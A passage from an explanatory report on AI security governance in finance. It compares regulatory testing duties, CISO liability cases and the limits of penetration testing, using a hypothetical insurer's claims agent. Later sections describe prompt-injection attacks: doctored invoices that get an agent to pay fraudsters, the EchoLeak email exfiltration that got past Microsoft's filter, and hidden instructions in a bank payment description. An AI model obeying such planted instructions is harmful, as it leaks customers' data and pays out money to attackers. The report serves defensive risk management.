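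Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert describes the first phase as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the second as covering life cycle controls and capability. Security testing presumably belongs with the life cycle controls. If so, MAS will expect boards to oversee AI risk for a year before it expects institutions to have the full set of controls or the staff to run them.

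A board could misread that gap as permission to wait, but it would then spend the year with a risk appetite for the claims agent and perhaps no good evidence of whether the agent stayed within it. Testing is also familiar to these institutions. The 2021 MAS guidelines on technology risk already advise a penetration test at least once a year, and after major changes, for any system directly accessible from the internet.

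Tan reports that respondents to the public consultation strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. This is unsurprising, since principles leave a company room to choose. The insurer might argue that an agent with a $500 limit needs only light testing. MAS could reply that the same agent opens policy records. The reported expectations don't set in advance how many tests would be enough.

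MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs for agents. MAS has also published a handbook, which Digital Policy Alert says 24 banks, insurers and other companies helped to develop. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* explains that the handbook accompanies the proposed guidelines, so readers may want to check it against the final guidelines.

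MAS's guidelines, unlike its notices, are not legally binding. An institution that ignores a guideline commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS may rate it as riskier.

### The EU's DORA makes testing a legal duty

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to about 20 kinds of financial company, including banks and insurers. For them, it largely replaces NIS2. DORA sets no separate rules for AI, but it regulates information and communication technology in general, so it covers an AI claims agent, which is software on a network.

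Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for managing technology risk. Directors must approve and oversee the arrangements for managing that risk and keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. National authorities can penalise individual members of the management body for breaches, under conditions set by national law.

The testing rules have two levels. The basic level requires all companies except very small ones to carry out appropriate tests, at least once a year, on every system that supports a critical or important function. A function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the company's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. An insurer's claims handling would almost certainly qualify. The testers may be employees or outsiders, but they must be independent, and the company must have a procedure for fixing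 the problems they find.

DORA leaves the choice of test fairly open. Its list of examples includes vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests. The insurer could scan the claims agent's servers every year without ever sending the agent a hostile invoice. A supervisor might object that the scan was not an "appropriate" test, but DORA's text does not specify which test would be appropriate.

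The second level is threat-led penetration testing, which applies to institutions that the authorities select, usually because their failure would affect other companies. They must have such a test at least every three years, and it differs from an ordinary penetration test in several ways:

1. The institution proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority validates the scope.
2. Specialists study which attackers are likely to target the institution and write scenarios based on how those attackers work.
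3. Testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks, while all but a small group of the institution's staff are unaware of the test.
4. The institution sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix them.

Such a test could show whether a determined criminal can get from a forwarded invoice to the payment system, if the scenarios include that route. If the scenarios concentrate on stolen staff passwords, the testers may never examine the claims agent. Three years is also a long time for a system whose model, tools and permissions might all change within months.

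At the end, the authority issues an attestation, which confirms only that the institution carried out the test according to the rules. An institution could receive one even if the testers had broken into every system they targeted. Directors could easily mistake the attestation for a certificate of security.

Under DORA, a company that buys technology from a supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the law. If a threat-led test covers the supplier's systems, the company must take steps to ensure that the supplier takes part. A medium-sized insurer may find it difficult to persuade a large AI developer to take part, but DORA allows several institutions to test a shared supplier together.

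In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The claims agent probably falls into this group. EIOPA tells national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems, including to their robustness and cybersecurity, and asks for measures in proportion to the risk. The opinion adds no new legal requirements.

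### New York wants two signatures

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. Its binding cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, is more specific than DORA about the yearly test. A company must have a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside the boundaries of its information systems, unless it qualifies for an exemption for smaller businesses. A test from inside starts as though the attacker already had some access, such as an employee's account. A qualified employee can do the testing.

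The company must also run automated vulnerability scans as often as its risk assessment requires, and promptly after any material change to its systems. Letting the claims agent make payments would arguably be such a change. The company would then have to run a scan promptly, but its next penetration test could be almost a year away. Scans mostly find known software flaws, which don't include the agent's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions.

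Part 500 requires the board, or an equivalent body, to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with the help of advisers if necessary. It must regularly review management's reports and confirm that the security programme has sufficient resources. The CISO must report to it in writing at least once a year, and the report must include plans to fix material weaknesses.

By 15 April each year, the company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must both sign either a certification that the company materially complied with Part 500 during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the sections the company failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the failures. A certification must be based on enough data and documentation to demonstrate compliance, and the company must keep those records for five years.

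The two signatories certify that the company complies with a regulation, and a company that has honestly certified compliance can still be hacked. But the department does check past certifications. EyeMed, which manages vision insurance benefits, paid a $4.5 million penalty in 2022 after an intruder got into a shared mailbox containing six years of customers' data. Nine employees had been sharing the login. The department concluded that EyeMed had never carried out an adequate risk assessment and that its past certifications were therefore improper.

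The insurer's claims agent reads a similar mailbox. Part 500 requires a company to update its risk assessment at least once a year, and whenever a change in its business or technology materially alters its cyber risk. If the insurer's assessment still described the mailbox as open only to clerks, the chief executive and the CISO would have trouble defending their signatures.

The department addressed AI in an industry letter of 16 October 2024, which states that it imposes no new requirements. The letter names four main risks: attackers using AI for convincing impersonation, attackers using AI for faster attacks, the data that a company's own AI collects, and the company's dependence on suppliers. It says that risk assessments should cover the company's own AI, its suppliers' AI and any weaknesses in AI applications. It also suggests watching for unusual queries that might be attempts to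 extract private information, which would be useful advice for the claims agent. The letter does not explain how to run a penetration test on such an agent.

### Existing rules in the UK and at US federal level

British financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority said it did not plan extra regulations for AI. Under the operational resilience rules, the boards of banks and larger insurers must approve a list of important business services and the maximum tolerable disruption to each. The company must then test whether it could stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. An insurer that relies on an AI agent to handle claims should therefore know what would happen if it had to switch the agent off.

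The regulators also ask selected institutions to undergo CBEST, a threat-led penetration testing scheme similar to DORA's. The Bank of England's supervisory arm has published principles on model risk that cover AI models, in which it sets duties for boards and says it expects independent validation. But the principles apply only to certain banks and focus more on whether a model is wrong than on whether someone can manipulate it.

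US federal banking agencies rely on enforceable information security guidelines that date from 2001. A bank's board, or one of its committees, must approve a written security programme and receive a report on it at least once a year. The bank must regularly test its key controls, basing the frequency on its own risk assessment, and people independent of the security programme must carry out or review the tests. The guidelines do not mention AI, and they do not apply to the hypothetical insurer, because the states are the main regulators of insurance in the US.

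### What binds and what advises

The four main regimes differ in who has to put their name to something, and in how much they have to say about AI.

| Regime | Who signs or approves | What to test | How often | What it says about AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Board oversees AI strategy and is ultimately responsible for security | Security controls, including those for agents and AI-written code | According to risk, with continuous monitoring | APRA names prompt injection, misuse of agents and weak assurance | Letter advises; CPS 234 binds |
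| Singapore | Board and senior management set risk appetite and policies | AI risks across the life cycle, including third-party AI | In proportion to risk; life cycle controls due by October 2028 | Covers all AI, including agents | Advises |
| EU (DORA) | Management body approves and is ultimately responsible | Systems behind critical or important functions | Yearly; threat-led tests every three years for selected institutions | No separate AI rules | Binds |
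| New York (Part 500) | Chief executive and CISO sign a yearly certification or acknowledgement | Information systems, from inside and outside | Penetration test yearly; scans according to risk and after material changes | 2024 letter applies existing rules to AI | Part 500 binds; letter advises |

The binding rules with fixed testing dates cover AI in the least detail, and the more detailed texts are advisory. An insurer could meet the yearly deadlines in both DORA and Part 500 without testing whether its claims agent can be manipulated. A supervisor who had read the Australian letter would probably consider this testing inadequate, but might find it hard to identify which rule the insurer had broken.

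Advisory texts still matter because supervisors use them to decide what "appropriate" or "sufficient" means in binding rules. A director who has received such a letter also can't easily claim they didn't know about the problem. For a New York insurer, the most useful question the chief executive can ask the CISO before April may be whether last year's penetration test included the claims agent and whether the testers tried to make it pay out.

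## Who owns the risk inside a company, and what can happen to the CISO?

Most companies have no rule like New York's yearly certification requirement, so they decide for themselves who is responsible for an AI system. Many have not decided, and the CISO may still be blamed if something goes wrong.

### Who answers for AI at large and small companies

IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives, asked 514 CISOs who at their company was primarily accountable for AI governance. The term broadly covers how a company decides on and controls its use of AI. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the answer depended heavily on company size. The table also uses *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) for the share of companies with a dedicated head of AI security.

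| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Most often accountable for AI governance | CISO accountable | Dedicated head of AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO (26%), then chief information officer (20%) | 26% | 6% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer (38%) | 11% | 9% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), then chief information officer (18%) | 7% | 18% |

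Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable. The figures for the largest companies are the least certain, because the chief AI officer's lead over the chief information officer in that group is only about three respondents.

The head of AI security is one of the fastest-growing roles in the survey. Among the largest companies, 18% have a dedicated head and 47% combine the role with another leadership job, for a total of 65%. Among companies with revenue under $1 billion, 38% combine it. A combined role could carry real authority over AI projects, or it could give a security manager a new title but no more time for the work. Boards have moved more slowly. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the rest have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

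Even a company that has filled all these posts may have nobody accountable for a particular system. At the insurer, the chief information officer could own the AI policy and a head of AI security could arrange the tests without anyone agreeing to be accountable for the money the claims agent pays out.

CISOs seem more confident where ownership is clear. IANS and Artico also surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026 about managing AI risk over the next two years. Naidu (2026), in *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership's AI Risk Understanding as Fair*, reports that 74% of the optimists had clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget (81% compared with half). These figures don't show that the optimists' systems were safer, since optimism is only an expectation about the future. IANS's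 *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* (2026) reports that 66% of CISOs have a dedicated AI policy but 71% have not tested their AI systems at all.

### Who gets the blame after a breach

For *The AI Speed Tax* (2026), Fastly, which sells web security services, commissioned Sapio Research to survey 2,000 IT decision-makers at large organisations about security incidents of all kinds. The survey was conducted online in late 2025. All respondents had some influence over cybersecurity, but they were not necessarily CISOs or directors. Of the respondents, 73% said the CISO is ultimately responsible when a breach occurs. While 43% said it was clear who was responsible for incidents, another 43% said it wasn't.

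Other surveys name the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board, according to *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026). Some of the disagreement may come from how the question is worded, because "a breach" suggests a security failure while "AI going wrong" could mean a chatbot giving bad advice.

Fastly also compared companies that call themselves "AI-first", meaning that they built AI into their core processes from the outset, with companies that don't. The AI-first group was worse off on every measure:

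- 51% were unclear about who handles incident response, against 23% of the others;
- 79% said the CISO is ultimately held responsible, against 57%;
- 44% said attackers had directly exploited AI in their latest incident, against 6%;
- they took 6.8 months on average to recover from an incident, against 3.9 months.

These correlations don't show that adopting AI early caused the slow recoveries. About three quarters of the respondents put their company in the AI-first group, which might contain more of the banks and technology companies that attackers favour. Part of the gap in AI exploitation exists because a company with little AI has little to exploit. Fastly's text gives that 44% figure as 34% in another passage. Fastly also sells the kind of product that the report recommends to AI-first companies.

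The finding about unclear ownership is more believable, if only because it does less to help Fastly sell its products. When an AI agent works across several departments' systems, each department has reason to think another is monitoring it.

### What Joseph Sullivan did at Uber

The worst a CISO usually faces after a breach is losing their job, but Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, has a criminal record. In 2016 two hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and information on 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber's data security because of an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it under oath ten days before the hackers contacted him.

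Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The hackers signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or its customers about the breach until new management disclosed it a year later.

In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the trial judge had wrongly rejected two of his proposed jury instructions.

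A three-judge panel upheld both of Sullivan's convictions in March (McKeown, *USA v. Sullivan*, 2025), and the appeals court refused to rehear the case in November. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025) reports the panel's view that neither the bug bounty label nor the nondisclosure agreements removed any illegality. Under this ruling, a company can't retroactively authorise a theft as research by signing a contract with the thieves.

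MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025) reports that Sullivan's lawyers argued the government had never before prosecuted an individual "for the way a company handled a cybersecurity incident". But prosecutors had to prove that Sullivan hid the breach from investigators, not just that he managed it badly, and people in other jobs have long been prosecuted for hiding information from investigators.

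Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the jury should have considered how closely the conduct was connected to the FTC's proceeding. His question did not cover the misprision charge. The U.S. Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026). The Supreme Court's docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) listed the request for the justices' conference of 25 June 2026. It is worth checking the outcome before relying on the obstruction conviction.

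The awkward case for the insurer would be a researcher who gets the claims agent to reveal another customer's medical history and then asks for a reward. Paying for the report is normal, but the insurer may still have to notify the customer or a regulator. The CISO should get legal advice on that before anyone calls the event "just a test".

### What the SEC alleged against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

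The SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown in October 2023, almost three years after the company disclosed the attack on its software updates. Brown had run security there before the attack and later became CISO. The SEC asked the court to fine Brown and bar him from serving as an officer or director of any listed company.

The SEC's main allegation concerned a "security statement" on SolarWinds' website, which told customers that the company enforced strong passwords and limited who could reach sensitive systems. According to the complaint, Brown had given an internal presentation describing access to critical systems as "inappropriate". The SEC alleged that the public statement was therefore fraudulent and that Brown knew this or was reckless about it.

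Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case in July 2024. The dismissed claims covered:

- press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which were too vague for an investor to rely on;
- the risk warnings in the company's filings, which were adequate;
- the company's first reports of the attack, which the SEC had judged with the benefit of hindsight;
- the company's internal controls, because the law that the SEC relied on requires accounting controls, and a password policy is not one.

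The last of these mattered most to other CISOs. If the SEC had won on it, weak security alone could have violated securities law at any listed company, even one that had described its security honestly. Engelmayer let the fraud claims over the security statement continue against both SolarWinds and Brown.

The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, before those claims reached trial, and agreed not to bring it again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court found that Brown had misled anyone, but he spent two years as a defendant. Engelmayer's ruling still suggests that a CISO can face a fraud claim over a security page on a website.

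### Is a breach alone enough?

Prosecutors accused Sullivan of hiding a breach, and the SEC accused Brown of describing the company's security as better than he knew it to be. Neither man was accused merely because attackers got in. A CISO who reports weaknesses accurately and does not mislead investigators has much less to fear from either precedent.

More recent charges fit the same pattern. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a former senior manager at a government contractor who allegedly misled auditors about a cloud platform's security controls. No prosecutor or regulator appears to have publicly charged a CISO over the security of an AI system so far. If one does, the most likely basis is a false claim about testing. For example, if the insurer's website promised that the claims agent "cannot disclose another customer's data" while the CISO held a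 red-team report in which it had done so, the facts would closely resemble what the SEC alleged in SolarWinds.

The distinction is less reliable outside these cases. In 2023 the FTC finalised an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed data on about 2.5 million people. The agency blamed Rellas partly for failing to hire a senior executive to run security. Under the order, he may have to set up a security programme at future companies.

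British regulators can also fine individual managers at financial companies for carelessness. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer platform in 2018. TSB had not been hacked, and nobody accused Abarca of lying. The authority found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A British executive who accepts an AI vendor's word that a claims agent is secure should worry more about this case than about Sullivan's.

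### Should one executive have to answer?

Supporters of a single accountable executive can argue that shared ownership slows the response to an attack. If the claims agent starts approving false claims overnight, somebody has to switch it off, even though honest customers will then wait longer for their money. If the head of claims, the chief information officer and the CISO all have to agree first, the agent keeps paying until they reach one another. Afterwards, each can blame someone else with some justification. An executive who expects to be held solely accountable has a strong reason to ask about the agent's permissions and payment limits before launch.

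The objection is that this person is often the CISO, who may not have chosen the system, set its permissions or controlled the budget. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs could take the blame for incidents they cannot prevent. The two surveys are consistent with this warning, although they asked different questions. CISOs own AI governance at only 7% of the largest companies, but 73% of Fastly's respondents, also at large organisations, hold the CISO ultimately responsible for a breach.

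Blaming someone without power doesn't improve security much either, because the threat of blame can only change decisions that the person can make. A CISO who has no veto and expects to be the scapegoat might object to every project, so that the objections no longer show which projects are risky, or might put as little as possible in writing.

Erwin (2026), in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, accepts that CISOs must answer for risks within their remit. But he wants boards to ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a known risk and, if it put off the work, who accepted the risk. Erwin is Fastly's CISO and so has a personal interest in the answer. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, takes a similar view. He told a security conference in October that the CISO rarely owns the business risk of deploying AI but has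 to make sure the company's leaders understand who does (Poireault, 2026, *AI Is Turning CISOs Into Business-Risk Translators*).

Both sides can have most of what they want if the single executive is whoever decides to run the system. At the insurer, that is the head of claims, who benefits from faster payments and can weigh that benefit against fraud. The CISO would still answer for the controls the security team operates, and for telling colleagues, auditors and regulators the truth about them. This seems fair, because a CISO can always tell the truth, whatever the budget.

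### What would protect the company, and the CISO

**Recorded risk acceptance** is the cheapest remedy. The executive who wants the system signs a short document stating what could go wrong and why the company is going ahead. For the claims agent it would include:

- the version of the model, and the tools and permissions it has;
- what the tests found and which problems remain;
- the largest plausible loss;
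- the CISO's recommendation, in the CISO's own words;
- an expiry date, and the changes that end the acceptance early, such as a new model or a higher payment limit.

The size of the possible loss helps determine who is senior enough to sign off on the risk. With 10,000 messages a day and a $500 limit on each payment, the theoretical worst case is $5 million a day, and probably no head of claims has the authority to accept that. If the payment software also capped total payouts at $20,000 a day, the head of claims might well be able to accept the financial risk.

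The head of claims can sign to accept a loss of the insurer's money, but can't consent to a leak of medical records on the customers' behalf or waive a legal duty to protect those records. Risk acceptances also tend to pile up. An executive who has signed 60 of them and renews them all without reading them isn't deciding whether to keep accepting those risks.

**Direct access to the board** stops other executives from softening the CISO's reports. A CISO who reports to the chief information officer may have to send criticism of that officer's project through that same officer. Direct access is becoming more common. In Fastly's survey, 44% of organisations had given the CISO a part in strategic decisions, and Hildreth (2026), in *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*, reports that executive-level titles are now the most common rank for security leaders. But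 access is wasted if the directors don't trust what they hear. Weatherford described a board meeting where a CISO struggled to connect security to the business, and the directors began to question whether the CISO understood how the company made money. The insurer's directors are more likely to act on "we could pay $5 million in false claims in a day" than on a list of software flaws.

**Indemnity and insurance** pay an executive's legal costs. An indemnity is the company's promise to cover those costs and sometimes any damages. Delaware law requires companies to reimburse certain officers who successfully defend themselves, but for conduct after 2020 this usually excludes the CISO, who therefore needs a written agreement. Directors' and officers' insurance can have a similar gap, because a policy may cover only formally appointed officers, and a CISO may not be one despite the title. Neither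 is likely to cover someone whom a court finds to have committed deliberate fraud.

Companies seem to like this remedy. In Fastly's survey, 94% had changed their policies in response to CISOs' growing accountability, and 45% were offering security staff more legal support. Erwin calls such measures "little more than self-preservation" and points out that they don't improve a company's security. The policy itself doesn't, but a CISO who isn't worried about paying for a lawyer may be more willing to record that the claims agent failed its tests.

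**Authority to stop a deployment** is the remedy that changes the most. A full veto would make the CISO responsible for business decisions, including how long customers wait for a payment, and a CISO whose job depends on avoiding breaches would probably use it too often. A veto also comes after the important design choices have been made. Erwin says in Fastly's report that if a team has to come to him for approval, he has "probably already failed". A power to pause is easier to defend. The CISO could block a launch, or remove the agent's power to pay, until the chief executive overrules the decision in writing. In an emergency, the CISO should be able to act before explaining why.

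### If the CISO objects and the business launches anyway

Suppose the insurer's testers send the claims agent 200 doctored invoices and it pays six of them. In two other tests, it reveals part of another customer's file. The CISO recommends waiting two months while engineers move the payment checks into separate software and limit the agent's access to records. The head of claims wants to launch next week, before the winter storms bring in thousands of claims.

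The CISO should not sign the risk acceptance, because a signature would suggest agreement and put the risk on someone who advised against taking it. The CISO can sign the account of the tests to confirm that it is accurate.

The head of claims could sign off on the fraud risk if the payment software had a firm daily limit. The chief executive should decide whether to accept the risk of leaked files, because a leak would harm customers and could bring in the data protection regulator. That decision should follow legal advice on whether the insurer may launch at all, and the board's risk committee should hear about the disagreement before the launch. If no one with enough authority will sign, the agent should not go live.

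The insurer might also have an option besides a full launch next week or a two-month delay. It could launch the agent only to draft replies, with access only to the record of the customer who wrote in, and leave payments to the clerks until the engineers have finished. A CISO who proposes a limited launch like this is harder to dismiss than one who only says no.

A CISO who is overruled still has to run the monitoring and report what it picks up. In New York the CISO also has to decide in April whether to sign the certification, and it would be no defence that the head of claims had accepted the risk if the agent had put the insurer in breach of the regulation. If the marketing department announces that the agent has "passed rigorous security testing", the CISO needs to get that statement corrected, and should go to the board if the chief executive refuses. An executive who accepts the risk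 of running the agent can't also accept the CISO's risk of standing behind a statement the CISO knows is false.

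## What does a standard penetration test miss in an AI system?

A company that advertises "rigorous security testing" has usually paid for a penetration test. Testers developed the method for ordinary software, so the insurer could pass a test without anyone sending its AI claims agent a hostile message.

### How an ordinary test works

Suppose the insurer hires a firm to test the website where customers file their claims. The test would go roughly as follows, with the middle steps taken from NIST's 2008 technical guide to security testing:

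1. The insurer and the testers agree on the scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* describes this as arguably one of the most important parts of a test and one of the most overlooked.
2. They write the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. The rules might ban anything that could crash the website during office hours.
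3. The testers map the website, identify the software behind it, and compare what they find with public databases of known flaws and with their own knowledge.
4. They exploit the likely flaws to confirm that they are real. A success may open up further systems, where the testers start mapping again.
5. They rate the severity of each flaw, often on a scale from 0 to 10, by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do.
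6. They write a report on what they found and how to fix it. MHCLG's *How to do penetration tests*, a UK government ministry's guide for its own teams, expects the lead tester to raise critical flaws immediately.
7. The insurer's engineers fix the flaws. CREST (2022), an industry body for security testers, also includes dealing with root causes and judging how effective the test was.
8. The testers repeat the attacks that worked, and close each finding if the attack now fails.

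A standard penetration test suits a website because a website is predictable. An attack that works on Monday will work on Tuesday unless somebody changes the software. Engineers can usually remove a flaw once they know where it is, and a well-built site never treats a customer's text as a command. The site customers use in June is also much the same as the one testers attacked in March, or at least the insurer has a record of what changed. The claims agent doesn't reliably have any of these properties.

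### Where the claims agent differs

A model can answer the same input differently each time, so the agent might refuse a doctored invoice at ten o'clock and pay it at eleven. A tester who sends the invoice once and sees a refusal has learned very little. The retest has the same weakness, because testers may close a finding after the agent happened to refuse once.

The agent can also change without anybody releasing new software. The supplier can update the model, and the insurer's own developers can rewrite the standing instructions in an afternoon. The UK Health Security Agency tells its teams to repeat a penetration test after "any significant architectural change". That rule is sensible for a website, but few developers would consider one new sentence in the instructions an architectural change, even if it affects which invoices the agent pays. *Beyond the "AI Pentest"*, an unsigned guide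 for security consultants, warns that a test report is out of date as soon as somebody retrains the model. This warning is slightly overstated, since any findings about the insurer's servers would still hold, but it is close to APRA's complaint about relying on point-in-time tests.

Testers sometimes work on a copy of a system to protect real customers' data. NIST recommends considering this, but warns that the copy usually differs from the real system, so testers can miss flaws. A copy of the claims agent would probably contain made-up customers and lack a working payment tool. The testers might get it to promise a payment and still not know whether the real payment software would release the money.

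Permissions are harder to test, because testers normally look for access that somebody shouldn't have. The claims agent is supposed to open policy records and approve payments. If a hostile invoice gets it to pay $480 to a fraudster, nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server, and the payment is within the agent's limit. A tester could confirm that the payment tool rejects requests from strangers but never test what happens when the agent makes the request on a stranger's behalf.

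A penetration test can also miss the parts of the system that the insurer doesn't own. The insurer can't authorise an attack on the model supplier's servers, and the scope may leave out the outside service that reads scanned invoices. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a survey of 450 security professionals by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. In the survey, 75% of organisations ranked third-party software as a top risk, yet 86% used vendors' tools without proof that anyone had tested their security.

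### Why the NCSC recommends limiting the damage

If testers find a SQL injection flaw on a website, engineers can fix it permanently, but they have no such fix for prompt injection. David C of the NCSC therefore suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers of ordinary software can solve the problem by making the program check who is asking, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because nobody can make it do this reliably.

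A fix can pass a retest without removing the weakness. Suppose the testers get the agent to pay a doctored invoice, and the engineers add a filter that blocks the testers' wording. The same invoice fails at the retest and the testers close the finding, but a fraudster who words the instruction differently still gets paid. David C warns against relying on such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but buyers should beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

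The alternative is to accept that somebody will occasionally fool the model, and to limit the damage. David C recommends "deterministic" safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies a fixed rule whatever the model produces. The insurer's payment software could refuse to pay into any bank account that isn't already on the policy. The records system could open only the file of the customer whose message the agent is handling. One drawback is that a customer who has just changed banks would have to wait for a clerk.

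Penetration testers can also test them properly. A daily cap on payments, for example, behaves the same way every time, and engineers can repair it if it fails. For a test from inside, the insurer could give the testers the agent's access instead of an employee's. The insurer might learn more from watching them attack the payment software directly than from another week of testing with hostile invoices.

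David C also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity. Attackers will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so a run of failed requests to the agent's tools may be an early warning. The insurer can also use a penetration test to check whether suspicious activity gets noticed, by asking its staff afterwards if they spotted the testers.

SQL injection became a serious problem because websites depended on databases before most developers protected against it. Attacks peaked around 2010, and safer designs became normal only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add models to most of their software. So far, researchers rather than criminals have found most of the publicly known flaws in these systems.

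### EchoLeak and later cases

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best documented of them. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could have extracted internal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past several defences, including a filter Microsoft had built to detect prompt injection.

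Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) puts the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

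A company that ran a penetration test in March 2025 would have missed the flaw if the scope left out Copilot. Even if the testers had found it, the company's engineers couldn't have repaired Microsoft's software, though they could have controlled how many documents Copilot was able to reach.

Willison had already seen the same pattern in about a dozen products. It occurs only in systems that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. The claims agent reads policy records, receives messages from the public and writes replies, so it meets all three conditions even if the insurer's code has no errors.

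Another case is closer to the insurer's situation. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a flaw in the assistant inside a digital bank's app. The researchers sent a customer €0.02 and hid instructions in the payment's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the app. An ordinary tester might well have checked whether text in that field could damage the bank's database, found that it couldn't, and stopped there. The two researchers work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, and their account is an advertisement, but Bunq is a named customer and the attack is simple enough to be believable.

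Other researchers have found similar problems in widely used products:

- In April 2026, Capsule Security reported that attackers could extract company data from Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce through public forms. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) notes that both companies have issued patches.
- In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.
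- Also in July, Rein Security said it had found a five-stage chain of flaws in a major retailer's shopping assistant, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026).

Criminals are also starting to use hidden instructions against deployed AI systems, according to Google and Forcepoint researchers cited in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026). Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* found that detections of longer malicious prompts, which are more typical of attacks hidden in content, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. If the same share applied to the insurer's mail, the agent would receive nearly 100 such messages a day. The real number could be far lower, because Check Point sells security products and its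 customers' traffic may look nothing like an insurer's inbox, but even one a day would be more than most yearly tests prepare for.

### The case for penetration testing

Penetration tests can find prompt injection if the scope includes the agent's behaviour, and an insurer can choose to include it. NIST's 2008 guide notes that testers often use non-technical methods, such as phoning an employee and asking for a password. Sending a persuasive invoice to an AI agent is similar to making that phone call.

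Several firms now sell tests designed for AI. Thompson's *Evolving red teaming for AI environments* describes IBM's version, which covers the model, the application built on it, the platform it runs on, and the pipeline developers use to train and release it. In Business Wire's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* (2026), however, Cobalt claims that generalist testers often lack the expertise to assess AI systems. One in five of the people it surveyed said that penetration test reports weren't detailed enough to show the true risk or help them decide what to fix first.

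The better argument for ordinary testing is that attackers often reach AI systems through ordinary flaws. *Beyond the "AI Pentest"* calls most AI vulnerabilities "cloud vulnerabilities wearing an AI costume". "Most" may be an exaggeration, but a well-known 2026 case fits the description.

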